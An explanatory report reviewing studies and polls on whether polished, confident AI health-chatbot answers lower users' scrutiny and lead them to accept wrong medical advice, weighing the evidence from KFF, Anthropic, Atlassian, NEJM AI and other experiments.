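# How fluent, confident AI answers affect user scrutiny in consumer health products

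## Consumer health chatbots, and what it means to scrutinise an answer

A consumer health chatbot is a program that answers the public's questions about symptoms, medicines, test results and treatments in ordinary conversation, with no clinician in between. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on a very large amount of text to produce similar text. This training lets it write fluently on almost any subject, but the content is less reliable than the writing is fluent, so a chatbot can give a wrong answer in the same clear, assured prose as a right one.

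Researchers worry that users may see less reason to question a well-organised, confident answer than a thin or clumsy one, and may then act on it when it is wrong. The right advice also often depends on patient context, meaning facts about the person such as age, pregnancy, other illnesses and current medicines. A related worry is that a fluent answer can be based on assumptions about such facts when nobody has stated or checked them.

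### The products

Some of these products are general chatbots that people also use for health questions, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Technology companies also sell AI tools to hospitals, which already have a system of licensing, malpractice liability and medical-device regulation. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) points out that consumer chatbots are outside that system, even though people ask them many of the questions they once asked clinicians.

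Other products are built for health. The best known is ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI opened to a small group of early users on 7 January 2026. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a separate space inside ChatGPT, with its own files and memories, where users could connect medical records, Apple Health and several wellness apps. OpenAI said the service was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and should support medical care without replacing it.

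The wider US rollout began on 23 July 2026, for logged-in adults on both free and paid plans. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that people with early access had held more than 70% of their health conversations outside the dedicated space. The design had changed by the time of the rollout, and users can now let ChatGPT draw on their connected information in any conversation. By default, the app asks permission before it does so. It also switches into its health mode automatically when it detects a personal health question. Even when Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) selected Health by hand for 50 patients' questions in August, it activated for only 42, as they report in *Challenges of Auditing*. The other eight all concerned somebody else's health, so a parent asking about a child may well be talking to ordinary ChatGPT.

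Connected records supply some patient context that a general chatbot would lack, but they can be out of date. OpenAI warns users that a medicine can stay on the list after the person has stopped taking it.

### How many people use them

The best recent figures for the United States come from KFF, a non-profit health policy research and polling organisation. Its May 2026 poll of 2,480 adults found that 29% use AI tools or chatbots for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024 (KFF, 2026).

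A few months earlier, KFF (2026) had asked 1,343 adults about the past year instead. In that time, 32% had used AI for physical or mental health advice, while 80% had asked a health professional and 68% had used a search engine. The most common physical-health use was looking up symptoms or general information, at 27% of all adults. For 19%, the use was getting an explanation of a test result or diagnosis, and 16% had used AI to help decide whether to seek care, where a wrong answer could most directly delay treatment. Of those who had used AI for health, 41% had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctor's notes.

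Users are mostly satisfied with the health information chatbots give them. Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, reported for the Pew Research Center that nearly all users find the information helpful. In KFF's March figures, 92% of physical-health users were at least somewhat satisfied with the quality of the answers, but only 19% were very satisfied. Neither result is strong evidence that the answers are accurate, because a user who cannot recognise a wrong answer has no reason to be dissatisfied with it.

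OpenAI's own counts are far larger, but one of them has been misreported. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) says that more than 40 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about healthcare each day, on topics from symptoms to insurance claims and hospital bills. The figure cannot be a count of ChatGPT Health users, because Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) carried it on 5 January, two days before OpenAI introduced that service. Yet Mount Sinai's press release *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* presents it as one. So does Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*, which also wrongly describes the 40 million as US adults. Both pieces concern a disputed test in which ChatGPT Health advised too little urgency for 52% of emergencies. The error makes that result seem to apply to tens of millions of people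 a day, when only a limited group had access to the service at the time.

According to OpenAI, the number of people who ask ChatGPT about health each week rose from over 230 million in January to more than 300 million in July. Both figures cover ChatGPT as a whole.

### Trust, reliance and scrutiny

Trust in a chatbot is an attitude, which *Why we believe chatbots* (Jaidka and Cai, 2026) defines as a user's willingness to accept an answer and act on it without first checking it elsewhere. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is the behaviour of adopting the answer or acting on it. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, drawn from the researchers Lee and See, and adds that trust is a broad impression of a system, while people decide case by case whether to rely on it.

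People can use AI without trusting it. Jaidka and Cai cite a survey of over 48,000 people in 47 countries in which two thirds used AI regularly but fewer than half were willing to trust it. A drop in self-reported trust is therefore weak evidence that people will behave differently.

Scrutiny is what a user does to test an answer: questioning the reasoning, checking facts, noticing missing information or getting a second opinion. Users who check little don't necessarily rely a lot on the answers, as a small survey shows. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people recruited online, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. Only 12 of the 63 had cross-checked what the chatbot told them, but only 30 had followed its advice. Both rates were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums or social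 media. Some users may have skipped checking because they had no plan to act on the advice, rather than because they believed it. The evidence is limited because it comes from 63 users reporting on their own behaviour, but it does show that a study measuring only checking or only reliance is hard to interpret.

KFF's figures need similar care. In the March poll, 58% of those who had used AI for physical health advice said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Some were no doubt seeking a second opinion, but others would have gone anyway. 41% of AI health users said a major reason for using AI was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider.

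Overreliance is the share of wrong answers that users accept, and underreliance is the share of right answers that they reject. A user who accepts everything shows complete overreliance and no underreliance, and the reverse is true of a user who rejects everything. Researchers therefore cannot determine from the acceptance rate alone whether people are judging answers well. Trust is "calibrated" when it matches what the system can do.

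DeVerna and colleagues retell a case that shows what overreliance can look like. A 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride from his diet consulted ChatGPT, replaced his table salt with sodium bromide, and was hospitalised with paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning. His physicians could not retrieve the conversation, so nobody knows how the answer was worded, what purpose it addressed, or whether it included a warning he did not heed.

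### Four properties of an answer

Discussions of "convincing" AI answers tend to conflate four properties that can vary separately. Polish is how smooth, complete and well formatted an answer looks, whatever its accuracy. Expressed confidence is how certain the wording sounds, not how likely the answer is to be right. Length is the number of words. Quality of reasoning is whether the stated reasons are true and support the advice.

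An invented example shows how an answer's confidence, polish, length and quality of reasoning can differ. A user asks whether it is all right to take ibuprofen for back pain while on lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug. The combination can harm the kidneys in some people. The reply "yeah thats fine" is confident but unpolished, and it gives no reasoning. A neat page of headings and bullet points concluding that the combination "may be suitable for some people" is polished but tentative. Four hundred words on how each drug works, with no mention of kidneys, would be long but omit the relevant risk. A single plain sentence advising the user to ask a pharmacist first, because both drugs affect the kidneys, is better reasoned than any of these.

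Good reasoning can also rest on an unverified assumption. Suppose the chatbot explains, correctly, that a short course carries little risk for someone with healthy kidneys, and then tells the user to go ahead. The advice follows if the user's kidneys are healthy, but nobody has established that they are. A reader who checks only whether the argument is coherent will miss this.

A lay reader can easily see that an answer contains an explanation, but will find it much harder to judge whether the explanation is good. In a summary of earlier experiments on AI advice, Zhou and colleagues note that explanations have increased people's reliance on the advice without making them better at telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

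These distinctions matter for experiments because changing one property usually changes others. Hedges add words, so a more tentative answer tends to be longer. Researchers sometimes group separate properties together, as Jaidka and Cai do when they report that users overestimate the correctness of answers expressed "confidently or elaborately". Properties also vary together in real products. Pu and colleagues found that the same model version can give answers of different length and formatting in the app and through the API, the programming interface that most researchers use.

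Whether confidence or fluency reduces scrutiny also matters for design. If confident wording stops people checking answers, a company can easily change it. If fluency is the cause, making answers less fluent is a much less attractive remedy, because clear, orderly writing also helps patients understand correct advice.

### Why polish might lower scrutiny

The argument starts from a finding in psychology that people tend to believe text more when it is easier to take in. Psychologists call this ease processing fluency. The usual explanation is that readers feel the ease without noticing where it comes from, and so mistake it for a sign that the statement is true. In two well-known results that Jaidka and Cai cite, readers judged statements in an easy-to-read font more truthful than the same statements in a harder one, and people rated rhyming aphorisms more accurate than non-rhyming versions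 with the same meaning.

These experiments changed the form of a statement while keeping its meaning fixed, so they are good evidence that form alone can shift a judgement of truth. But the statements were single sentences in which the reader had no personal stake, while a chatbot's reply may run to several paragraphs about the reader's own chest pain. The experiments also compared easy versions with harder ones, whereas somebody whose chatbot is always polished has no clumsy version for comparison. Research on fonts and rhymes therefore can't establish whether the effect holds for chatbot answers.

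Until recently, a clear, well-organised page about thyroid medication took effort to write, and a person able to write it usually knew something about the subject. Readers could treat polish as a rough sign of knowledge and often be right. That sign no longer works with language models, because they produce polished prose in every answer with no extra effort.

This is plausible, but much of it is conjecture. Jaidka and Cai support one part of it, citing credibility research which finds that people usually judge expertise by quick cues, such as professional design or a confident tone, rather than by careful analysis. They add that the same system produces a chatbot's cues and its content, so the cues give no independent information about accuracy. The claim that readers take polish as evidence of effort goes beyond this, and the claim that they still do so when they know a machine wrote the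 text goes further still. Regular users might learn to recognise a chatbot's stock phrases and discount them. Jaidka and Cai consider it unsettled whether people trust chatbot style more or less than human writing.

The argument that users have limited ability to check answers is better supported. A user wrongly told that a mole is harmless may not find out for years, whereas bad directions soon become obvious. Zhou and colleagues observe that people seeking health information may lack the medical knowledge to verify an answer reliably, and Jaidka and Cai cite an expert review of GPT-4's answers to medical licensing questions that found errors only domain knowledge would reveal. Experience doesn't correct the problem either. DeVerna and colleagues describe a user whom a chatbot wrongly reassures and who never connects a delayed diagnosis to that conversation.

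Chatbots also remove a clue that search engines used to give users about badly framed questions. A badly framed search returns visibly poor results, so the user rewords it, but a chatbot's answer reads as well as any other even when the question is badly framed, for example because it leaves out a pregnancy.

In KFF's May poll, 56% of adults were confident they could tell true from false health information from AI chatbots. Confidence was higher among those who used AI for health at least monthly (69%) than among those who used it occasionally or never (51%). The poll did not test whether respondents could actually tell the difference. Frequent users may have learned something about spotting errors, or they may have been more confident to begin with.

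It is therefore reasonable to suspect that people check polished answers from health chatbots less. DeVerna and colleagues say that users "may mistake polished language for reliability" and skip verification. Jaidka and Cai go further and write that cues such as politeness and coherence reduce critical scrutiny. But they also cite evidence that users are more likely to cross-check a chatbot with human experts in medicine and law, where the stakes are high. Someone who has found a lump has a reason to be careful that someone rating aphorisms does not. The claim that polished answers make anxious readers check less is thus the least supported part of the argument and the most important one here, and only experiments with chatbot answers can test it.

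### Counting accepted errors

Suppose that polish does lower scrutiny. It still would not follow that users come to more harm, because the models that write better may also be right more often. What does the damage is a wrong answer that the user accepts. If *e* is the share of answers that are wrong and *a* is the share of those wrong answers that users accept, then

accepted errors per 100 answers = 100 × *e* × *a*.

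The numbers below are invented, and they assume that every accepted error does damage.

| Invented product | Wrong answers per 100 | Share of wrong answers accepted | Accepted errors per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough prose, wary users | 10 | 60% | 6 |
| Polished, half the errors | 5 | 90% | 4.5 |
| Polished, slightly fewer errors | 8 | 90% | 7.2 |

Users of both polished products accept 90% of wrong answers. Those whose product makes 5 errors per 100 answers are still better off than the wary users of the rough product, and it is reasonable for them to check less, since checking takes time and finds fewer errors. Those whose product makes 8 errors per 100 are worse off, even though it is more accurate than the rough one. The break-even error rate is about 6.7%, at which users accept 6 wrong answers per 100, as users of the rough product do. In general, when the share of wrong answers that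 users accept rises by half, the error rate must fall by a third to keep the number they accept the same.

The value of *a* has to come from wrong answers only. If users accept 90% of all answers, that figure is little help in estimating *a*, because most of the answers may be right.

A rise in *a* also does not prove that users have become careless. Suppose the rough product makes 10 errors in 100 answers: 4 blatant ones that everybody catches and 6 plausible ones that everybody accepts. If developers remove the blatant errors, the error rate drops from 10% to 6% and acceptance of wrong answers rises from 60% to 100%, even though users have not changed. Users still accept 6 wrong answers in every 100. The improvement in accuracy did not reduce harm because it removed only errors that users were already catching.

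The calculation so far leaves out underreliance, when users reject right answers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the wary users reject 20% of the rough product's 90 right answers, or 18, while users of the polished product with 8 errors per 100 reject only 5% of its 92 right answers, or 4.6. The polished product then leads to 1.2 more accepted errors but 13.4 fewer rejected right answers than the rough one. On those figures, it is the better product unless an accepted error does more than about eleven times as much harm as a rejected right answer.

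In medicine that ratio varies widely with the question. Someone having a heart attack may die if they accept a wrong "this can wait", and rejecting a correct "go now" can be just as deadly. Someone with heartburn who rejects a correct "this can wait" spends an evening in an emergency department unnecessarily. A single average over all health questions would hide these differences, so the ratio has to be calculated separately for urgent and routine questions.

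To apply the formula to a real product, a researcher needs to know the error rate and how often users accept wrong answers, both for the same questions and the same kind of users. Accuracy benchmarks measure only the error rate, and trust questionnaires don't measure either.

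## Polished output and checking: Anthropic's conversation data and Atlassian's experiment

If polished output lowers scrutiny in general, signs of this should appear in everyday chatbot use on any topic. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) looks for such signs in 9,830 conversations on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, from 20 to 26 January 2026. In the title, "fluency" means the user's skill in working with AI, not how smoothly Claude writes.

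### Checking in ordinary Claude conversations

Anthropic kept only conversations with several exchanges and screened out greetings, test messages and small talk. It started from a list of 24 behaviours it considers signs of safe and effective AI use, 11 of which are visible in a chat. A classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4, one of the company's own models, marked whether each conversation showed each of those 11 behaviours.

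Three of these behaviours are forms of scrutiny: noticing that Claude may be missing context, checking facts, and questioning Claude's reasoning. Anthropic compared how often they occurred in conversations with and without an "artifact", its word for output such as a program, document or interactive tool. Artifacts appeared in 1,209 conversations, or 12.3% of the sample.

| Behaviour | With artifacts | Without artifacts | Difference (percentage points) | Relative fall |
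|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing missing context | 15.8% | 21.0% | −5.2 | 25% |
| Checking facts | 5.5% | 9.2% | −3.7 | 40% |
| Questioning reasoning | 13.0% | 16.2% | −3.1 | 20% |

The relative falls are a calculation from the published rates, and the 3.1 reflects rounding.

A drop of 3.7 points is substantial when so few people checked facts to begin with. At the rate in the other conversations, about 111 of the 1,209 artifact conversations would have included a fact check, but only about 66 did. Anthropic gives no margins of error. If the conversations are independent, the sample sizes imply margins of roughly 1.4 to 2.2 points on these differences, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The low base rates are at least as striking as the drops, since about nine in ten conversations without an artifact contained no visible fact check.

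Scrutiny varied far more with iteration, meaning that the user builds on Claude's earlier replies instead of accepting the first one and moving to a new task. Users questioned Claude's reasoning in 17.9% of the 8,424 conversations with iteration, compared with 3.2% of the 1,406 without it. They noticed missing context in 22.8% and 5.7%, respectively. Some of this gap probably follows from the definitions, because a user who challenges an answer has not simply accepted it and moved on. Longer conversations also give people more chances to show any behaviour.

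Iteration can't explain why users questioned Claude's reasoning less in conversations with artifacts, though. Users iterated in 94.1% of those conversations and 84.5% of conversations without artifacts. That difference alone would be expected to raise the rate of questioning by about 1.4 percentage points, but the rate was 3.1 points lower.

### Other explanations for the gap

Anthropic compared conversations that contained artifacts with conversations that didn't, which doesn't measure the effect of polish, because Claude's ordinary replies are fluent and well formatted too. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that users check less the more polished the output looks, but nobody had tested for that graded relationship. Anthropic comes close to the same claim in its advice to users, where it treats artifacts as "polished outputs". It is more careful when discussing the result, and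 offers polish as only one of three possible explanations.

Another possible explanation is that the tasks differ. Somebody who wants a web page layout has few facts to check. Users also gave more instructions when they wanted an artifact. They made their goal clear in 64% of those conversations, compared with 49.3% of the rest, and provided examples in 52.9%, compared with 39.5%. A user who has supplied the relevant context has less reason to complain later that it is missing, so part of the largest drop in the table may reflect better preparation.

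The remaining explanation is that people check artifacts outside the chat, for instance by running the code. Anthropic's *How people check Claude's work* (September 2026) draws on interviews with 129 people who had registered for the company's courses. Of these, 51% described checking Claude's output against something external, such as a source document, their own data or another person. With code, this usually involved tests. Most were experienced users and all had volunteered, so the percentage doesn't apply to users in general. Still, transcripts evidently miss a good deal of checking.

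*Getting good at Claude*, a later Anthropic guide that draws on more than 50,000 conversations, similarly concedes that users often verify an output just by looking at it, which the classifiers do not fully capture. It also warns that looking catches only visible errors, not wrong assumptions or missing context.

The classifiers may also have treated the two kinds of conversation differently. A user who writes "this button doesn't work" has found a fault in an artifact, but a classifier designed to detect challenges to Claude's reasoning might not count it. Anthropic does not report checking the classifiers' labels against those of human readers.

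The data therefore show only that, in one week, people who had Claude make something voiced less scrutiny in the chat than other users did. This finding is hard to apply to health. A question about a symptom usually gets an ordinary written reply, which would put the conversation in the group without artifacts, so the comparison gives almost no information about whether people check a polished health reply less than a rough one.

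### An experiment with planted flaws

Atlassian's *AI polish makes it harder to spot problems* describes an experiment that varied polish while keeping the content the same, which is necessary to find out whether polish itself matters. Atlassian makes software for workplace teams. Its Teamwork Lab recruited 950 full-time knowledge workers and analysed responses from 903 after removing suspicious ones. Each participant reviewed a colleague's draft proposal to reduce IT help desk requests by building a self-help website.

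The researchers planted two flaws in the proposal. It had no plan for getting employees to use the website, and it measured success by site visits although the aim was to reduce help requests. One group read an unpolished version. A second read a version with AI polish, by which Atlassian means corrected grammar, added formatting and business language in place of plain words. A third read the polished version with the label "Status: Early Draft" and an explicit request for feedback.

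Reviewers who read the polished version without a label were 22% less likely to flag the missing adoption plan than those who read the unpolished version, and 15% less likely to flag the wrong measure of success. They were also 18% less willing to give feedback. Atlassian assigned the versions at random, so differences between tasks or users can't easily explain this result, though they might explain the one in the Claude data.

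The size of the effect is unclear because Atlassian doesn't publish the detection rates. If half of the people who read the unpolished version caught a flaw, a relative fall of 22% is 11 percentage points, but if only one in ten did, the fall is about two points. Atlassian also gives no margins of error, and a language model classified the reviewers' written answers. The company ran the study itself and published it on its own site. Its recommendation that users keep polishing with AI and add a label suits a company that sells AI features, although the harm it reports is not an obviously convenient finding.

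Reviewers spent 62% more time on the polished version and read it 31% slower, which suggests it was harder to read. This doesn't fit the idea that people believe text more readily when it is easy to read. If most of the reviewing time went on reading, the two figures also imply that the polished version was longer, so the experiment may have changed length as well as polish.

A better explanation may be that the document seemed finished. Reviewers were 2.5 times as likely to rate the polished version as highly finalised, and 1.7 times as likely to agree that its author had put in a lot of effort. People may see less point in criticising finished work, or may feel awkward about criticising a colleague who worked hard on it. If so, some reviewers noticed a flaw and didn't mention it. The business language may also have made the flaws harder to notice. The published results don't distinguish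 between these explanations.

The early-draft label lowered the share of reviewers who saw the polished document as highly finalised from 37% to 21% and returned willingness to critique to the level of the unpolished version. Atlassian claims that this "almost entirely negates" the effect of polish, but doesn't report how many flaws reviewers who saw the label caught. Since the label always came with a request for feedback, the request may account for most of the change.

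Polish sharply reduced flaw detection among workers under 30 and among entry-level staff, but made no meaningful difference among managers or people aged 46 and over. Atlassian attributes the difference to experience. But each version had only about 300 readers if the groups were equal, so the subgroups are probably small, and the company reports no test of whether they differ from one another. If the pattern is real, knowing the subject protects people, and lay readers of medical advice would lack that protection. The interviews with Claude users suggest something similar. Of the 62 who named a barrier to checking Claude's work, more cited a lack of expertise than anything else, although Anthropic had expected time pressure to come first.

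### How often people accept a chatbot's wrong answers

Neither company measured whether people act on or adopt what they read. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) measured adoption in three experiments with a total of 1,372 participants. Participants solved puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

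Participants could consult a chat assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation either way. In the first experiment, people without the assistant answered 45.8% of questions correctly. People with access to it scored 71.0% on questions where it was set to be right and 31.5% where it was set to be wrong. These figures include questions on which they chose not to consult it.

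When participants consulted the assistant, they adopted 79.8% of its wrong answers (overreliance) and rejected 7.3% of its right ones (underreliance). The 79.8% overstates the assistant's influence, because people tend to reach the same wrong answers without help. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence that it misled people. Access to the assistant also raised participants' average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, even though about half of what it told them was wrong.

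Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of AI answers "cognitive surrender". The name goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because someone who relies on a usually accurate tool has not necessarily stopped thinking. Participants had good reason to expect a well-known chatbot to solve short puzzles correctly, and they were unlikely to suspect how often the hidden instructions made this one wrong.

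Their other experiments tested whether circumstances change this behaviour. A limit of 30 seconds per question lowered accuracy overall but made little difference to how often people followed wrong advice (72.3%, against 74.6% without the limit). A small payment for each correct answer, together with immediate feedback, had a much larger effect, raising the share of wrong answers that people rejected from 20.0% to 42.3% and the share of right answers they accepted from 87.6% to 92.2%. People therefore became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. Shaw and Nave always combined payment with feedback, so either could be responsible. Someone worried about a symptom already has a strong motive to get the answer right, but rarely learns within seconds whether the chatbot was wrong.

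These experiments did not test the effect of polish. Shaw and Nave attribute surrender partly to the assistant's fluent and confident output, but every participant who consulted it used the same model, and no group saw a clumsy or hesitant version. They list fluency and presentation only as factors that probably matter. Their results show that people often accept wrong answers from a fluent chatbot, but not whether they would accept fewer from one that wrote badly.

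### From office documents to health advice

Atlassian's experiment, which used a plan with planted flaws, is the only one of these studies that isolates something close to polish. Its results make it credible that rewriting the same plan in a more finished style can reduce the criticism it receives. The Claude data are compatible with this, but they could look the same if polish had no effect. One company's experiment with a single document is weak evidence even about offices in general.

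The effect of polish could be weaker or stronger in health than in office work. Atlassian asked people to review a draft, whereas a person who asks a chatbot about a rash wants an answer and hasn't been told to look for faults. People may already check health answers so little that polish makes less difference. But they may also take more care, as Jaidka and Cai's evidence on cross-checking suggests. Chatbot users also have no colleague's feelings to spare, so the effect could be weaker if politeness explains much of the office result.

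The type of error also matters. Any attentive office worker could see that a plan to build a website needs some way to bring people to it, but lay readers cannot spot many medical errors. Almost nobody would notice such an error in either a polished or an unpolished answer, yet polish could still make people more willing to follow the advice. A study that counted only the flaws people found would miss that harm.

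A direct test would give lay people the same wrong medical answer in polished and rough versions, and record whether they check it and whether they act on it. Studies in which lay people rate accurate and inaccurate medical answers are closer to this test than studies involving code or office proposals.

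## Wrong medical answers that read well: the NEJM AI study and experiments on explanations

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked 300 members of the public to judge short answers to medical questions. Doctors had written some of the answers and an AI had written the rest, including many that physicians considered inaccurate. NEJM AI published the study in 2025, after it appeared as a preprint. It directly addresses whether lay people can tell a bad medical answer from a good one, though its results are weaker than its title suggests.

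### How physicians sorted the answers

Shekar and colleagues took 150 patient questions, along with registered physicians' replies, from the telemedicine site HealthTap. They then had GPT-3 answer the same questions. GPT-3 dates from 2020 and is several generations older than the models in today's health products.

Four physicians then judged whether each AI answer was accurate, marking it "yes", "maybe" or "no". An answer counted as high-accuracy if nobody said "no" and at most two said "maybe". Answers with mostly "maybe" marks or worse counted as low-accuracy, and 44% of the AI answers fell into this group. A low-accuracy answer is not necessarily wrong, because three "maybe" marks and one "yes" were enough to put it in that group.

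The physicians also appear to have known that they were marking AI answers, which may have lowered their ratings. In the same study, six other physicians rated the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing which was which, and found no significant difference in accuracy. Physicians who did know the source rated the AI's answers clearly lower. Some of the low-accuracy answers may therefore have been about as good as the doctors' own.

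### How lay readers rated them

Each participant read ten questions with answers, picked at random from 30 doctors' answers, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy ones. In the first experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% of the time for doctors' answers, 53% for high-accuracy AI answers and 50% for low-accuracy ones, no better than chance. Yet they rated their confidence in these guesses at nearly 4 out of 5, whether they were right or wrong.

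A second group of 96 people judged the answers without knowing their source. They said whether each answer was valid, then rated their agreement with several statements about it, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Judgement | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| I understood it | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
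| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| I would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| I would look for more information | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 |
| I would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

People rated high-accuracy AI answers significantly better than doctors' answers on validity, trustworthiness and completeness. They also rated low-accuracy AI answers slightly better than doctors' answers, though these differences were not statistically significant, and called 87% of the low-accuracy answers valid. None of the three stated intentions differed significantly between the groups.

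Shekar and colleagues measured trust and intentions but not reliance. Participants read about a stranger's problem, imagined themselves as the patient, and rated the answers without acting on them. Their ratings therefore can't establish the paper's claims that they tended to follow "potentially harmful medical advice" and to seek unnecessary care. Following the AI's advice would not always cause harm, either. One of the published answers, on cannabis and blood-pressure medicines, mainly advises asking a healthcare provider.

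In the third experiment, 100 people saw the same kinds of answers under a label chosen at random: "doctor", "AI" or "doctor assisted by AI". The label made little difference to most ratings. People trusted high-accuracy AI answers more when they were labeled "doctor", but that label had no measurable effect on trust in low-accuracy answers. With only about 33 people per label, the study could easily have missed an effect, so this result doesn't show that readers sensed something wrong with the low-accuracy answers.

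Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) surveyed 142 people about their trust in health information. Participants trusted text from a language model more than text from human professionals, but they also trusted text labelled "human" more than text labelled "AI", regardless of who wrote it. Users of a health chatbot always know that its answers come from an AI, so Shekar and colleagues' unlabelled ratings may overstate how much those users would trust the same answers.

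### Was it the writing?

The AI's answers in the NEJM AI study were short and simple. Low-accuracy answers averaged 40 words, high-accuracy ones 44 and doctors' answers 47, and the three groups did not differ significantly in length, sentiment or a standard readability score. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, and described the treatment. GPT-3's one-sentence reply, that the surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed", was neither confident nor well reasoned.

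The AI's answers were probably still more polished than the doctors'. The doctors' published replies include misspellings and clipped phrases, and participants said they understood the AI's answers better. But the answers also differed in content, so the comparison can't show whether polish or content mattered.

The ratings may mean that readers are swayed by style, that they can't judge the medical content, or both, since a reader who can't assess the content has little but the style to go on. If style sways readers, they should accept the same wrong answer more often when it is polished. If the only problem is that they can't judge the content, they should accept wrong answers about as often as right ones, however they are written. Experiments on explanations help separate these explanations because they compare a bare answer with the same answer plus reasons.

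### Longer explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues varied the length of explanations. Some of the 301 participants saw multiple-choice questions on academic subjects such as high school physics and world history, and others saw trivia; the study was not designed to test medical advice. For each question, participants read a language model's answer and estimated the probability that it was right.

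In one set of experiments, people saw a long explanation, a short one, or just the answer with a statement of how sure the model was. For one of the models, the typical lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words. People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. There was strong evidence that length mattered beyond the presence of an explanation, since the data were 25 times as likely if confidence differed between long and short explanations as if it didn't.

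Long explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with AUC, the chance that a person gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers with no explanation, and the evidence moderately favoured no real difference between the two.

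This looks like an effect of style. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people process explanations shallowly and take length as a sign of accuracy. But other results from the same experiments show that participants had little other basis for judging the answers. On the multiple-choice questions, they also gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right in 33% of cases and the model in 39%, so more scepticism would have made them slightly less accurate.

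People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject also did not judge the model's answers detectably better than others did. This makes KFF's finding that frequent users of health chatbots feel more confident about spotting false information less reassuring.

Steyvers and colleagues also simulated a model whose wording matches its internal confidence, by keeping only the cases where the two agreed. People were then better at telling when the model was likely to be right, but their own answers were no more accurate. They could recognise a doubtful answer without knowing the correct one, though a patient who doubts an answer can at least ask a pharmacist.

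### How readily people accept a bare wrong answer

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured whether people adopted an AI's answers, which is different from whether they felt confident in them. In the experiment, 308 US adults each answered eight questions with the help of a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Theta gave either a bare answer or an answer with an explanation, source links or both. The questions came from children's fact books, including one on the human body, so a few covered facts such as whether lungs or skin contain more water, but none involved advice to a patient.

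*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports a newer experiment, in which 125 high school graduates judged whether an AI had correctly answered maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Again, half of the answers were wrong. The participants knew some science but were unlikely to be able to solve the problems, which is roughly a patient's position with a medical answer. One group saw only the answer, and another also saw the full reasoning trace, the steps that some models produce before answering. The rest saw the answer with a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments on both sides.

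| Task | What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Trivia | Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Trivia | Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Trivia | Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |
| Exam problems | Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Exam problems | Answer and reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
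| Exam problems | Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Exam problems | Answer and argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Exam problems | Answer and arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In both experiments, people accepted most wrong answers even when the answer was a single sentence with no explanation. On the trivia questions, adding an explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. Averaged over replies with and without sources, explanations raised acceptance by about 7 percentage points for wrong answers and 9 for right ones.

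Trust in the AI accounts for only part of that 78.2%. Kim and colleagues chose two-option questions that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer correctly unaided, so most people would have picked the wrong option anyway. This selection of questions also explains why bare wrong answers did better than bare right ones.

Explanations barely changed reliance, but they had a much larger effect on whether people wanted to know more. Participants could write a follow-up question or say that they were satisfied. When Theta's answer was wrong, 65.3% wrote a question if it came without an explanation, compared with 27.6% if it came with one. If follow-up questions are a form of scrutiny, explanations cut scrutiny of wrong answers by more than half. Some of the drop must be harmless, though, because an explanation already answers the "why?" that a bare answer prompts.

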